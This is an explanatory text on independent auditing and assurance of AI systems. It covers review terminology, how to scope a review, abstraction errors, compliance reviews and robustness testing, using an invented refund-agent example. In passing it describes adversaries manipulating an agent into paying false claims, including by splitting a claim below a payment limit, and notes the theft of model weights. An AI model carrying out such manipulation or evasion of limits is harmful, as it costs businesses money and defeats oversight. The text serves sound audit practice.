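# Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems: Reviewing Technical Robustness and Governance Evidence Together

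## What third-party assurance of an AI system is

In third-party assurance of an AI system, a reviewer independent of those who build, sell or use the system examines evidence about it and states a conclusion. The reviewer tests how the system behaves and reads the records that show how people build, change and control it. Outside review has a long history in company accounts and workplace safety, but it is new for AI. Its vocabulary is not yet settled, and different laws and schemes call the reviewer an auditor, an assessor or an evaluator.

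Suppose an employer wants software that ranks job applicants, and a vendor promises that its product is safe, accurate and fair. The employer can try a demonstration copy on a few old applications, but it cannot see the training data or the log of last month's changes to the model, and it probably has nobody on staff who could attack the software as a determined applicant might. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a similar problem for people choosing between the most capable AI systems. The developer knows the details but has a stake in the answer, while outsiders without that stake often lack the access needed to judge the risk. One solution is an independent reviewer with access to non-public information. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), calls the aim "justified trust", meaning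 trust based on reliable evidence.

### The three parties

The basic structure comes from accountancy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules accountants follow when they review something other than historical financial information, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines the standard roles. The responsible party answers for the thing under review. The practitioner (the reviewer) gathers evidence, judges it against criteria, which are the benchmarks for that particular review, and expresses a conclusion. The intended users are the people, other than the responsible party, whose confidence the conclusion should raise. In the hiring case, the vendor is the responsible party and the employer is the intended user. These roles can shift. Once the employer is using the software, a reviewer might examine that use for the benefit of applicants or a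 regulator.

Either side, or both, may hire the reviewer. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, asks reviewers to assess and demonstrate their independence whoever pays. It also warns about reports that the responsible party plans to publish on its website, where anybody might read them. Reviewers should take on such work only if they can identify a typical user of the report, because otherwise they may be unable to decide whether the criteria are suitable. For example, an error rate that would satisfy a software engineer may be useless to a personnel manager.

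The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give "third-party" a precise meaning in their vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020). The provider of the product carries out a first-party review, and someone with a user's interest in the product carries out a second-party review. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same division between supplier, purchaser or user, and independent entity. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if the report carries a different company's name. Regulators who act to protect consumers appear among the examples of second parties because they represent users.

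Not all writers on AI follow this scheme. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, Bogen (2025) reports that "second party" commonly means any reviewer who has a contract with the organisation under review. An outside firm that the vendor pays but does not control would therefore be a third party under the ISO/IEC scheme but a second party under this usage. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) require only that reviewers be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include the vendor's own internal audit department. To interpret the label "third party", a reader also needs to know who hired the reviewer and who controlled the work.

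### Evaluation, audit, attestation and the rest

Several terms name different steps of the same work, but people often use them interchangeably. The table gives the usual meaning of each, with the hiring software as the example. It follows Brundage and colleagues for evaluation and verification, the IAASB for assurance, the reference site StandardsPortal for accreditation, and ISO/IEC for the other terms.

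| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or analysing properties of a system, or of the organisation that operates it | Measuring how often the software rejects qualified applicants |
| Verification | Confirming whether a specific claim is true | Checking the error rate in the vendor's brochure |
| Audit | Gathering information and judging objectively how far something meets requirements set beforehand | Comparing the vendor's testing and release practice with a written standard |
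| Conformity assessment | Any demonstration that something fulfils stated requirements; the family name for testing, audit, certification and accreditation | All the work that leads up to a certificate, and the certificate itself |
| Attestation | Issuing a statement that something fulfils the requirements | The signed statement |
| Certification | Attestation by a third party about a product, process, organisation or person | A certificate from an independent body |
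| Accreditation | Third-party attestation that a reviewing body is competent for a particular task | A national body's approval of the certifier |
| Assurance | Gathering enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises users' confidence | The whole review, from planning to report |

Evaluation, verification and audit produce findings. Attestation is the formal statement that may follow. ISO/IEC call it a declaration when the vendor makes it about its own product, and certification when a third party makes it. Accreditation applies to the certifier, not the software, so a buyer who hears that a product comes from an "accredited" company has reason to ask what was accredited. ISO/IEC note that attestation does not by itself give contractual or legal guarantees.

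Accountants use "attestation" somewhat differently. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the reviewer measures the subject against the criteria, and the reviewer then concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement. For example, the hiring software's vendor might state that its staff test every new model for bias before release, and a reviewer would report on whether that statement is accurate. In a direct engagement, the reviewer does the measuring, which here could mean running the bias tests.

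Reviews also differ in where their criteria come from. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), separates reviews that check a developer's own claims from reviews that apply criteria independent of those claims. Checking claims lends itself to yes-or-no answers, and consumer-protection law already offers remedies for false claims. However, if a vendor claims little, the review has little to check. Independent criteria avoid this problem, but someone has to write them, and NTIA observes that reviews may be needed before standards are ready.

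### The quarrel over "audit" and "assurance"

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University distinguish assurance from audit, which they treat as one large part of assurance. In their account, an audit examines an AI system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive, finding what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance covers both the outcomes and the processes behind them, and runs throughout the system's life. It is also more constructive, with the reviewer working alongside the people responsible to reduce risks.

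Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for nearly everything that Kim and colleagues call "assurance". Their audits cover an organisation's activities, records, technologies, claims and internal decision-making on safety, and continue as systems change. They use "assurance" for the confidence that an audit provides, which they grade on a four-step scale. Most of the disagreement is about connotation, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already used "audit" this broadly and say they chose "assurance" to signal a more proactive and potentially voluntary attitude.

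The IAASB excludes consulting from assurance, and ICAEW warns that a reviewer who helps to design a control (a rule, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure) may later have to judge its own work. ICAEW would let a reviewer carry out a readiness check and make recommendations beforehand, but not design or implement the controls. The constructive approach that Kim and colleagues favour is therefore compatible with independence only if the reviewer stops at readiness checks and recommendations, and continuous collaboration makes that limit harder to keep.

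### Process audits and technology-oriented audits

A more useful division applies whichever term is used. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the research, Mökander (2023) distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties and capabilities of AI systems, from process-oriented audits, which examine the governance structures and quality management of the organisations that provide them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the same division. NTIA made a similar distinction when it sorted the subjects that public commenters wanted reviewers to cover, listing system performance and impact separately from processes such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

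The two kinds have different origins. Mökander dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements. Safety auditing grew out of workers' pressure over conditions in industrial Britain. Both traditions inspect records and procedures, and safety auditors also use checklists and interviews. Social scientists used "audit" for a kind of field experiment. In one, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks. Technology-oriented audits of AI systems often work the same way. The reviewer varies the inputs and infers from the outputs what the system is doing.

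Such a test needs no permission from the vendor if the product is open to the public, and Mökander considers it well suited to gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination. It is less useful for finding causes. Mökander retells a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil in which a woman with a competitive CV could not get a job because a data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode and added an alleged crime to her file. A reviewer who fed clean test applications into that vetting system might have found nothing wrong, while one who examined how the data got into it would have had a better chance of finding the error.

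Process audits are designed to answer that second kind of question. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), a case study of the drug company AstraZeneca, found them well suited to checking claims about a provider's quality management and to managing risks throughout a system's life. The study also recommends being realistic about their limits, and reports that the main difficulties organisations meet in AI audits mirror classical governance problems. Mökander warns that safety auditing can decay into box-ticking, which wastes money and can also raise the risk of accidents by creating a false sense of security.

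Mökander complains that researchers on the two sides seldom talk to each other. The argument for linking the two kinds is that tests of inputs and outputs detect bad behaviour, and an examination of process can trace its source. Mökander considers them compatible and would make the tests part of the broader procedure. A linked review therefore needs evidence of technical robustness, meaning how well a system keeps performing acceptably under unusual inputs, changed conditions and deliberate attack. It also needs governance evidence, meaning records, logs and testimony that show who decided what about the system, under which rules, and whether people followed them.

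Technical tests and governance records can each mislead when reviewed alone. Suppose a reviewer tests the hiring software in March and finds it accurate for every group of applicants. In April the vendor replaces the underlying model, so the March results describe a version that nobody uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading in this way within days or weeks. The reviewer would need the change log to discover the switch. Now suppose the vendor has perfect minutes, signed approvals and a complete training log, but the software still ranks qualified applicants with foreign degrees at the bottom because no one thought to test for them. Kim and colleagues call process and outcome "complementary but incomplete signals" of quality. They acknowledge that their framework does not establish that good process causes good outcomes. They treat this as a widely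 accepted premise that would take long studies across many fields to prove. Good records give a reviewer some reason to expect a sound system, but the reviewer still has to test it.

### Breadth of inquiry and independence

Reviews also differ in how much they ask and in how free the reviewer is to ask it. Bogen treats these as two separate axes. The first, scope of inquiry, runs from broad to narrow in four bands:

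- Exploratory: reviewers look for harms of any kind, known or not. They might interview applicants about the hiring software or invite testers to misuse it.
- Structured: reviewers work through a defined list of possible harms.
- Focused: reviewers study one harm in depth, say bias, through statistics, the training data and the way recruiters act on the rankings.
- Specific: reviewers compute one measure or check one requirement, such as the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that the software selects most.

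Broad inquiries can find unforeseen problems, but critics can dismiss them as unrigorous, and an organisation that runs its own can avoid awkward topics. Narrow inquiries give results that people can compare and act on, but they miss whatever they don't measure, and people can still argue over a single number. Bogen cites the lending company Upstart, which reached an impasse with its outside monitor over how to decide whether a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy existed. They disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty.

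The second axis is independence, which Bogen divides into low, moderate and high. It is low for staff who review their own company's product, usually moderate for outside reviewers under contract, and high for journalists, academics and advocacy groups who work without the company's involvement. Independence depends on who chooses the systems and the questions, who decides what to publish, and whether the reviewer hopes for more business.

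Two reviews of hiring software show how much reviews in the middle band can vary. The auditing firm ORCAA reviewed a HireVue product, and HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. The report did not state how far HireVue had influenced the wording of the findings. The academics who reviewed a pymetrics product published their contract, protocol and budget. The money went to their university as a research grant before they delivered results, and pymetrics could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

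The axes vary somewhat independently, so a reviewer can ask a very broad question with great freedom or a very narrow one with almost none. Reviewers at the high end of Bogen's scale tend to see only the public version of a product, usually after release, and may not notice when the company changes it. Governance evidence is held inside the organisation, so a reviewer normally needs its cooperation to get it, which tends to move a combined review towards the middle of the scale. Courts can reduce this reliance on cooperation. In a settlement over claims of discriminatory housing advertisements, the US Department of Justice required Meta to engage an outside reviewer to check its compliance reports. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the department could object and ask the court to choose another. The agreement also listed the information Meta had to hand over and sent disputes to the court.

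## How the scope of a review is set

The Meta settlement listed in advance what the reviewer would see. Most reviews don't involve a court, so the reviewer and the client have to agree on a written scope statement themselves. It sets out what the review will examine, for which risks and over what period, and what it will leave out.

An invented case shows the choices involved. A British retailer of household goods runs an AI agent on its website that handles refund requests. When a customer types a complaint, the agent looks up the order, compares the complaint with the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or hands the case to a member of staff. It can issue refunds of up to £200 without approval. The retailer built the agent on a language model rented from an outside developer. The retailer's fraud insurer wants an independent review before renewing the cover.

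### The decisions in a scope statement

A request to "review the refund agent" leaves most of the scope open. The reviewer could examine the language model alone, the whole agent with its instructions and payment tool, or the retailer as an organisation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of the context readers need to interpret a review. It includes whether the reviewers tested a bare model or a model with the software around it, and whether they measured what it can do or what it tends to do. The second distinction matters to the insurer because a skilled fraudster may be able to talk the agent into paying a false claim even if the agent almost never overpays an honest customer.

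The reviewer also has to specify which version of the system the review covers. In Kim and colleagues' specimen report, the reviewer names the system, the organisation, the date to which the findings apply, and the people interviewed with their roles. A date may be enough for a system that seldom changes. For the refund agent, the reviewer should also record the model version, the wording of the instructions, the connected tools and the payment limit, because staff could change any of these in an afternoon. The reviewer should define the uses and users just as precisely, because testing only refund claims that customers typed in English on the website would provide little evidence about a telephone version.

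Risks and criteria are easy to confuse. A risk, such as "Customers may obtain money with false claims", identifies what the reviewer should examine. A criterion, such as "The agent pays none of 300 false test claims", is a standard for judging the result. The period often has two parts, since a reviewer might spend three weeks testing the agent and then read change records covering six months. The scope statement should include methods and access because they affect how much confidence a clean result justifies. A reviewer who could only chat with the agent might miss a duplicate payment that the payment log would show.

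When reviewers exclude something, Brundage and colleagues ask them to give a reason, such as lack of resources, irrelevance or denial of access. The insurer reading the review should worry more if the reviewer left out the payment log because the retailer refused to hand it over than if the reviewer ran out of time.

Published reports often omit these details. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies. They gave each item 0, 1 or 2 for how fully the report covered it. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators examined, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure only reporting, so a well-run evaluation could still score badly.

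Brundage and colleagues recommend that reviewers register their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, which makes it harder to adjust the tests to suit the results. They also want reviewers to be free to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected, because a company can use a narrow scope to technically meet its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined. A reviewer can do both by keeping the original plan and adding dated amendments that give reasons for each change, so that readers can tell which tests were planned and which were added later.

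### Four abstraction errors

A reviewer can be right about everything inside the scope of a review and still mislead people about what lies outside it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a wrong conclusion by treating a part, or a simplified picture, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

**Portfolio blindness** occurs when a company runs many systems and the reviewer examines only the most visible or best-behaved one. Suppose a developer invites a reviewer to test its public chatbot, which reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the developer's engineers use an internal version that has fewer safeguards and permission to change the company's code. The finding about the chatbot would be true, but it would not apply to the riskier internal version.

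**Configuration drift** occurs when the settings around a model change but the model stays the same. Suppose the reviewer tests the refund agent in October. In November, ahead of the Christmas returns, a manager raises the payment limit to £500 and loosens the fraud filter. The language model hasn't changed, so the retailer may sincerely believe that the review still applies. A review can also fail to cover the live system from the first day of testing, if the copy the reviewer receives never matched it.

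An AI system can fail even when each of its parts passes its own test. For example, a customer who bought a £900 sofa claims a refund in five parts of £180. The language model rates each complaint as plausible, and the payment tool correctly confirms that each sum is below £200. No component adds up the payments, so the agent refunds the full £900 without any member of staff seeing the case. Strong controls may also keep a worrying model fairly safe. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) surveys research on auditing such interactions, which looks beyond the model to how AI systems are connected.

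A company can protect its product well but its trade secrets badly. A developer's public service might have login checks, usage limits and staff who watch for abuse, while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stored on a server that dozens of contractors can read. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen, and think other cases have probably gone unreported.

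### Company or product?

Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the most important level of analysis. They propose that the lead reviewer examine it through three lenses. The models and systems lens covers the company's models, including those still in development, and the filters, instructions and security measures around them. The computing hardware lens covers how much hardware the company has, how secure it is and what the company uses it for, which can reveal an unannounced large training run. The governance lens covers who decides what, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners. It also helps the reviewer decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a risk report deserves more caution if its author needed a product to ship that week.

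They sort the risks into four categories:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files.
- Information security failures, including theft of weights or customer data and sabotage of the systems themselves.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

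Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-harms. The categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. But an incident database is a poor guide to slow or unprecedented harms, and the list leaves out gradual social changes such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. The choice of criteria can further narrow the range of risks reviewed. They read California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier developers, as not covering emergent social phenomena, so a reviewer who took criteria only from those laws would not ask about emotional dependence.

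The argument for reviewing the whole company is strong when the claim is about the whole company. If a developer says that it keeps catastrophic risk low, tests of one chatbot cannot verify that claim, because the danger may come from an internal model or a stolen one. Developers tend to describe a narrower task. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents third-party assessment mainly as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Such assessments are useful, but all four abstraction errors remain possible.

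Cost is the main obstacle to a wider review. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that reviewing one system over several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer review that also covers company practices might cost $1 million or more, and continuous review of the whole company several million dollars a year. A wider review also exposes more secrets and takes more staff time. As a compromise for now, they recommend the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) as the baseline for frontier AI in general. At that level the reviewer focuses on one system and knowingly risks several abstraction errors. The baseline therefore falls well short of a company-wide view, and readers should not take a report at this level as a verdict on the developer.

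A company-wide review can leave out information that the buyer of a single product needs. If the retailer's insurer received a favourable report on the developer's security, computing and safety culture, it would still not know how often the refund agent pays false claims. Treating a finding about the whole company as a finding about one of its products is also an error, and such a review makes it more likely.

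Brundage and colleagues do not claim to solve this problem. They exclude companies that only deploy or integrate other firms' models, and they expect particular uses to be assessed separately. So what a review should cover depends on the claim being assessed. For the refund agent, the reviewer should examine the product and the people and procedures in the organisation that can change it. The review can leave out the retailer's warehouse software and hiring policy.

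### Following the rules and having good ones

A reviewer can ask whether people followed an organisation's rules or whether the rules are good enough. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. Suppose the retailer requires a manager to approve every change to the refund agent, and the records show a signature each time. The retailer has complied, but the rule is a poor safeguard if the manager approved each change from a one-line email without seeing any test results.

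The distinction between compliance and adequacy matters most for frontier safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Homewood and colleagues deal only with compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to assessing adequacy. It scores the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap by using practices that others have already published. The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it,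 so a cautious company with a thin document would score badly.

Weak wording also undermines compliance reviews. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. A reviewer can hardly find a breach of a promise worded this way. Companies also made some frameworks less specific when they revised them, so a compliance review needs to state which version it used. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of "violation" is still unclear. Developers may promise less if they are more likely to be penalized for breaking a promise than for making a weak one.

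Outside checks on compliance were still rare at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to new frameworks, scarce public information and a lack of standardised external audits. Demand for outside checks is likely to grow, especially now that Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

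Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that might do the work. The table gives their ratings, which date from May 2025.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
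| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No row in the table is rated high in every column. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining providers, for example by having an accounting firm hire an AI evaluation firm as a subcontractor. This fills the gaps in expertise, but it costs more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

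Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources include staff interviews and observation of people at work. Technical sources include system logs, test results and access to the model. Each further tier lets the reviewer check more and usually exposes more sensitive material. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, so a company that is reluctant to give full access may have a legitimate security concern.

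The reviewer must also decide how to grade compliance. The easiest way is to grade against the framework as written. The reviewer marks each commitment as met, partly met or not met. One such commitment might be to seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities. Readers can easily compare the result with the published framework. However, two reviewers may disagree about whether a single email to a professor counts as seeking external feedback.

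A control framework makes the commitment more concrete. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the company wants its safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable) to stay accurate after release. The controls are two named monitors, an escalation procedure for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection and notes any deviations.

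The last option is to grade the maturity of each process on a five-step scale. For example, if a company has promised to forecast dangerous capabilities, it is on the lowest step when it makes few forecasts or none. On the third step, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and uses the results in management decisions. Homewood and colleagues think such grading probably goes further than a compliance review needs, since compliance requires only one defined level.

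Controls are easier to test than vague promises, but in the scheme that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company or a firm it hires chooses them. In the mock example, all five controls could be in place and the safety case could still be wrong if neither monitor had the skill to notice. A reviewer who accepts the company's controls without question also accepts its view of what the promise means, so a little adequacy review is hard to avoid even in a compliance engagement.

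Homewood and colleagues also combine the options into packages. In the most modest one, a Big Four firm uses structural sources to grade the framework as written, at a time the company chooses. They consider this feasible for a first review, and it may get a company used to outsiders. But it is weak evidence of compliance, because an accountant with little knowledge of AI would be reading organisation charts to decide whether the company had kept loosely worded promises. In the most comprehensive package, specialists and the accounting firm carry out a review every 12 months, using all four tiers and testing a detailed set of controls.

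### How long a conclusion holds

A reviewer can state in advance which changes should lead readers to stop relying on each conclusion. Staufer and colleagues ask for such "obsolescence criteria", and their examples are substantial further training of the model, new system components and a new setting of use. Brundage and colleagues would go further and tie the status of certificates to such changes. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system. After a material change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until a reviewer had looked again.

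Deciding which changes are material is the hard part. Accountants have working thresholds for financial errors, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed equivalent. If every edit to the refund agent's instructions voided the review, the retailer would either stop improving the agent or stop reporting edits. If only a new model counted, the manager who raised the limit to £500 would not have to tell anyone. One workable answer is to rerun standard tests after a small change and conduct a new review after a large one. The list should also cover changes that the retailer does not control, because the developer may update the rented model on its own schedule.

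Homewood and colleagues compare three ways of timing a review. A company that commissions reviews when it likes can pick a moment when it expects to do well. A fixed schedule prevents that, but staff may behave unusually well around the expected date. Tying reviews to events such as a release makes use of this, because the good behaviour then comes when the risk is greatest. However, companies are likely to resist anything that might delay a release, and problems can grow unnoticed during long gaps between events.

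Annual review is a common minimum. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, the requirement is an independent assessment at least once a year, and reviewers check that a provider's audit policies cover automated model updates, retraining and machine-learning libraries from other suppliers. A year is reasonable for a management structure and very long for an agent whose instructions change every week. Brundage and colleagues therefore match the timing to the pace of change:

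- Governance, safety culture and other slow-moving matters get a deep review every six or twelve months.
- Training runs, releases and serious incidents each trigger a review of their own.
- Fast-changing matters, such as settings and the behaviour of the live system, get continuous automated monitoring.

Monitoring does not replace the other two. The retailer can learn from an alert within minutes that refunds have doubled since Tuesday, but someone still has to find out whether the cause is a failing agent or a faulty batch of kettles.

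### A scope statement for the refund agent

The insurer, the retailer and the reviewer agree on the following statement. It uses three of the four risk categories from Brundage and colleagues, although they designed them for frontier developers.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose and readers | The insurer will use the report to decide whether to renew its cover for refund fraud. The retailer's board will also receive it. |
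| Responsibilities | The retailer supplies complete and accurate records and a faithful test copy of the agent. The reviewer gathers the evidence and states a conclusion on each criterion. |
| Object | The refund agent on the retailer's website: the rented language model, the retailer's instructions to it, the refund policy, the order and payment tools, the fraud filter, the £200 payment limit and the hand-over to staff. The object includes the retailer's procedure for changing any of these. |
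| Version and configuration | The configuration live on 5 October 2026. The reviewer records the version of every component and compares the test copy with the live agent at the start and end of testing. |
| Uses and users | Refund claims that customers in the UK type in English, for orders placed on the website. |
| Risks | Misuse: customers obtain money with false claims or by manipulating the agent. Unintended behaviour: the agent overpays, pays twice or refuses valid claims. Information security: the agent reveals another customer's data. |
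| Criteria | (1) The agent pays none of 300 false test claims. (2) On 1,000 past claims, it reaches the same decision as two experienced refund staff in at least 95 per cent of cases. (3) It never pays more than £200 in total on one order without staff approval. (4) It reveals no other customer's data in any test. (5) Before every change in the period, the retailer ran its standard tests and a named manager approved the results, as its procedure requires. (6) That procedure, if staff follow it, would catch a change that made the agent fail criteria 1 to 4. |
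| Period | Tests from 5 to 23 October 2026. Records from 1 April to 30 September 2026. |
| Methods | Scripted claims, open-ended attempts to trick the agent, a replay of past claims, inspection of payment and change records, and interviews. |
| Access | A test copy with a dummy payment account; the instructions, tool code and refund policy; conversation and payment logs without customers' names; all change records; and interviews with the head of customer service, the fraud manager, the engineer who maintains the agent and two refund staff. The reviewer sees only the inputs and outputs of the language model. |
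| Exclusions | The developer's training data, model weights, computing hardware, security and internal decisions, because the developer refused access. Claims in other languages, because of the budget. Telephone and shop refunds, because the agent does not handle them. Emergent social phenomena, because the reviewer considers them unlikely in short conversations about refunds. Compliance with consumer law, because the insurer did not ask for a legal opinion. |
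| Validity | The conclusion expires on 30 April 2027. It lapses earlier if the model version changes, if the retailer adds a tool, language or sales channel, if it raises the payment limit or loosens the fraud filter, or if one incident costs more than £10,000. After any edit to the instructions or refund policy, the retailer reruns the standard tests and sends the reviewer the results within five working days. |

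Criterion 3 caps the total for an order because a limit on single payments would let the £900 sofa through. Criterion 5 tests whether the retailer follows its change procedure, and criterion 6 tests whether that procedure is adequate, so the retailer could pass criterion 5 and fail criterion 6.

The most serious exclusion from the review is the model's developer. The reviewer can show how the rented model behaved inside the agent in October, but cannot tell the insurer how well the developer guards the weights or tests its updates. Brundage and colleagues hold that a review of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Few retailers could insist on such an audit, so the insurer has to ask the developer for separate evidence or set a premium that reflects the uncertainty.

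## Technical robustness: what is tested and what a test can show

The refund agent's scope statement sets pass marks, such as paying none of 300 false claims. What the insurer can conclude from a pass depends on how the reviewer chose the claims and how closely they resemble what customers and fraudsters will send. Most of these pass marks concern technical robustness, which has several parts, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

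The retailer may have tuned the agent on summer complaints about garden furniture. In December it will handle gift orders, where the person complaining is often not the buyer, so the reviewer should include claims from other seasons to test how it handles changed data. Noise and faults need their own tests, with misspelled messages, blurred photographs and an order database that times out. When the database times out, the agent should hand the claim to a member of staff rather than guess. Deliberate attacks need separate tests too, because an attacker searches for inputs that make the agent fail. A language model also usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same claim can get different answers on different runs, which a reviewer who runs each claim only once will not notice. If the agent approves a valid claim in 90 per cent of runs, the chance that it approves the claim in all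 five of five runs is only 59 per cent.

Accuracy, security and safety overlap with robustness but are not the same. Accuracy is how often the agent is right on a given set of cases, and an agent that is right on 97 per cent of tidy claims may do much worse on untidy ones. Security is the protection of systems and data against intruders. It can fail even when the agent's decisions are robust, for example if a thief steals the password to the payment tool. Safety is about preventing harm. An agent that refuses every claim is extremely hard to trick but harms honest customers, and a fragile agent may do little harm if a payment limit restricts the losses from its mistakes.

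In European policy, the phrase "technical robustness and safety" goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which calls for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of data, lists four components of the robustness requirement: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. Article 15 of the EU AI Act later covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. Because the guidelines group all four components under one heading, a vendor could claim "technical robustness" based on accuracy figures alone, so a buyer should ask which component the vendor tested.

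### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let x be a refund claim, y the correct decision and f(x) the agent's decision. A loss function ℓ scores each decision, here 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The ordinary expected loss is

R(f) = E( ℓ(f(x), y) )

where E is the average over D, the distribution of claims that customers actually send. If the agent decides 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen claims wrongly, the estimated loss is 0.03.

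To measure robustness, the reviewer also asks how badly the agent could do if somebody altered each claim. Let S(x) be the set of allowed versions of claim x, including the original. The worst-case loss is

R_S(f) = E( max ℓ(f(x′), y), taken over every x′ in S(x) )

A claim now counts as an error if the agent gets any allowed version of it wrong. Suppose the testers write 20 rewordings of each of the 1,000 claims without changing the facts, and the agent gets at least one version wrong for 150 claims. The worst-case loss on the 1,000 claims is then at least 0.15, five times the ordinary loss. It could be higher because there are far more than 20 ways to reword a claim, and the agent might get one of the untested versions wrong. Testing more rewordings of the same claims can therefore raise the figure but not lower it.

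The same notation covers the other parts of robustness. Changed data means replacing D with another distribution, such as December's claims. If outputs vary between runs on the same claim, f(x) is random, so the average has to cover repeated runs as well as different claims.

The choice of S(x) sets the scope of the test. If the set contains only misspellings, the refund agent may look very robust. Adding rewordings, forged photographs and a £900 claim split into five parts can raise the loss but never lower it, so a vendor who wants a flattering number has a reason to prefer a small set. A set can also be too large. If it lets testers change "the lamp arrived broken" to "the lamp works perfectly", the correct decision changes too, and the test counts a sensible refusal as an error. Image recognition researchers often avoid this problem by allowing only a tiny change to each pixel. There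 is no comparable measure for changes in a sentence's meaning, so people have to judge which rewordings are fair, and a report that calls the agent robust should list the changes it covers.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind language models. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), groups the methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 24029*, a certifier's guide to Part 1, describes a workflow in which the tester sets robustness goals, then writes a plan that includes the test environment, data collection and criteria for interpreting results before running the tests.

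Statistical methods test a system on a sample of inputs to estimate how often it fails. ISO/IEC value them because they can cover a wide range of conditions when there are too many possible inputs to check them all. They suit language models well because a reviewer needs only inputs and outputs. However, the estimate applies only to the kind of input sampled. Part 3, which covers these methods, was still a draft standard in mid-2026.

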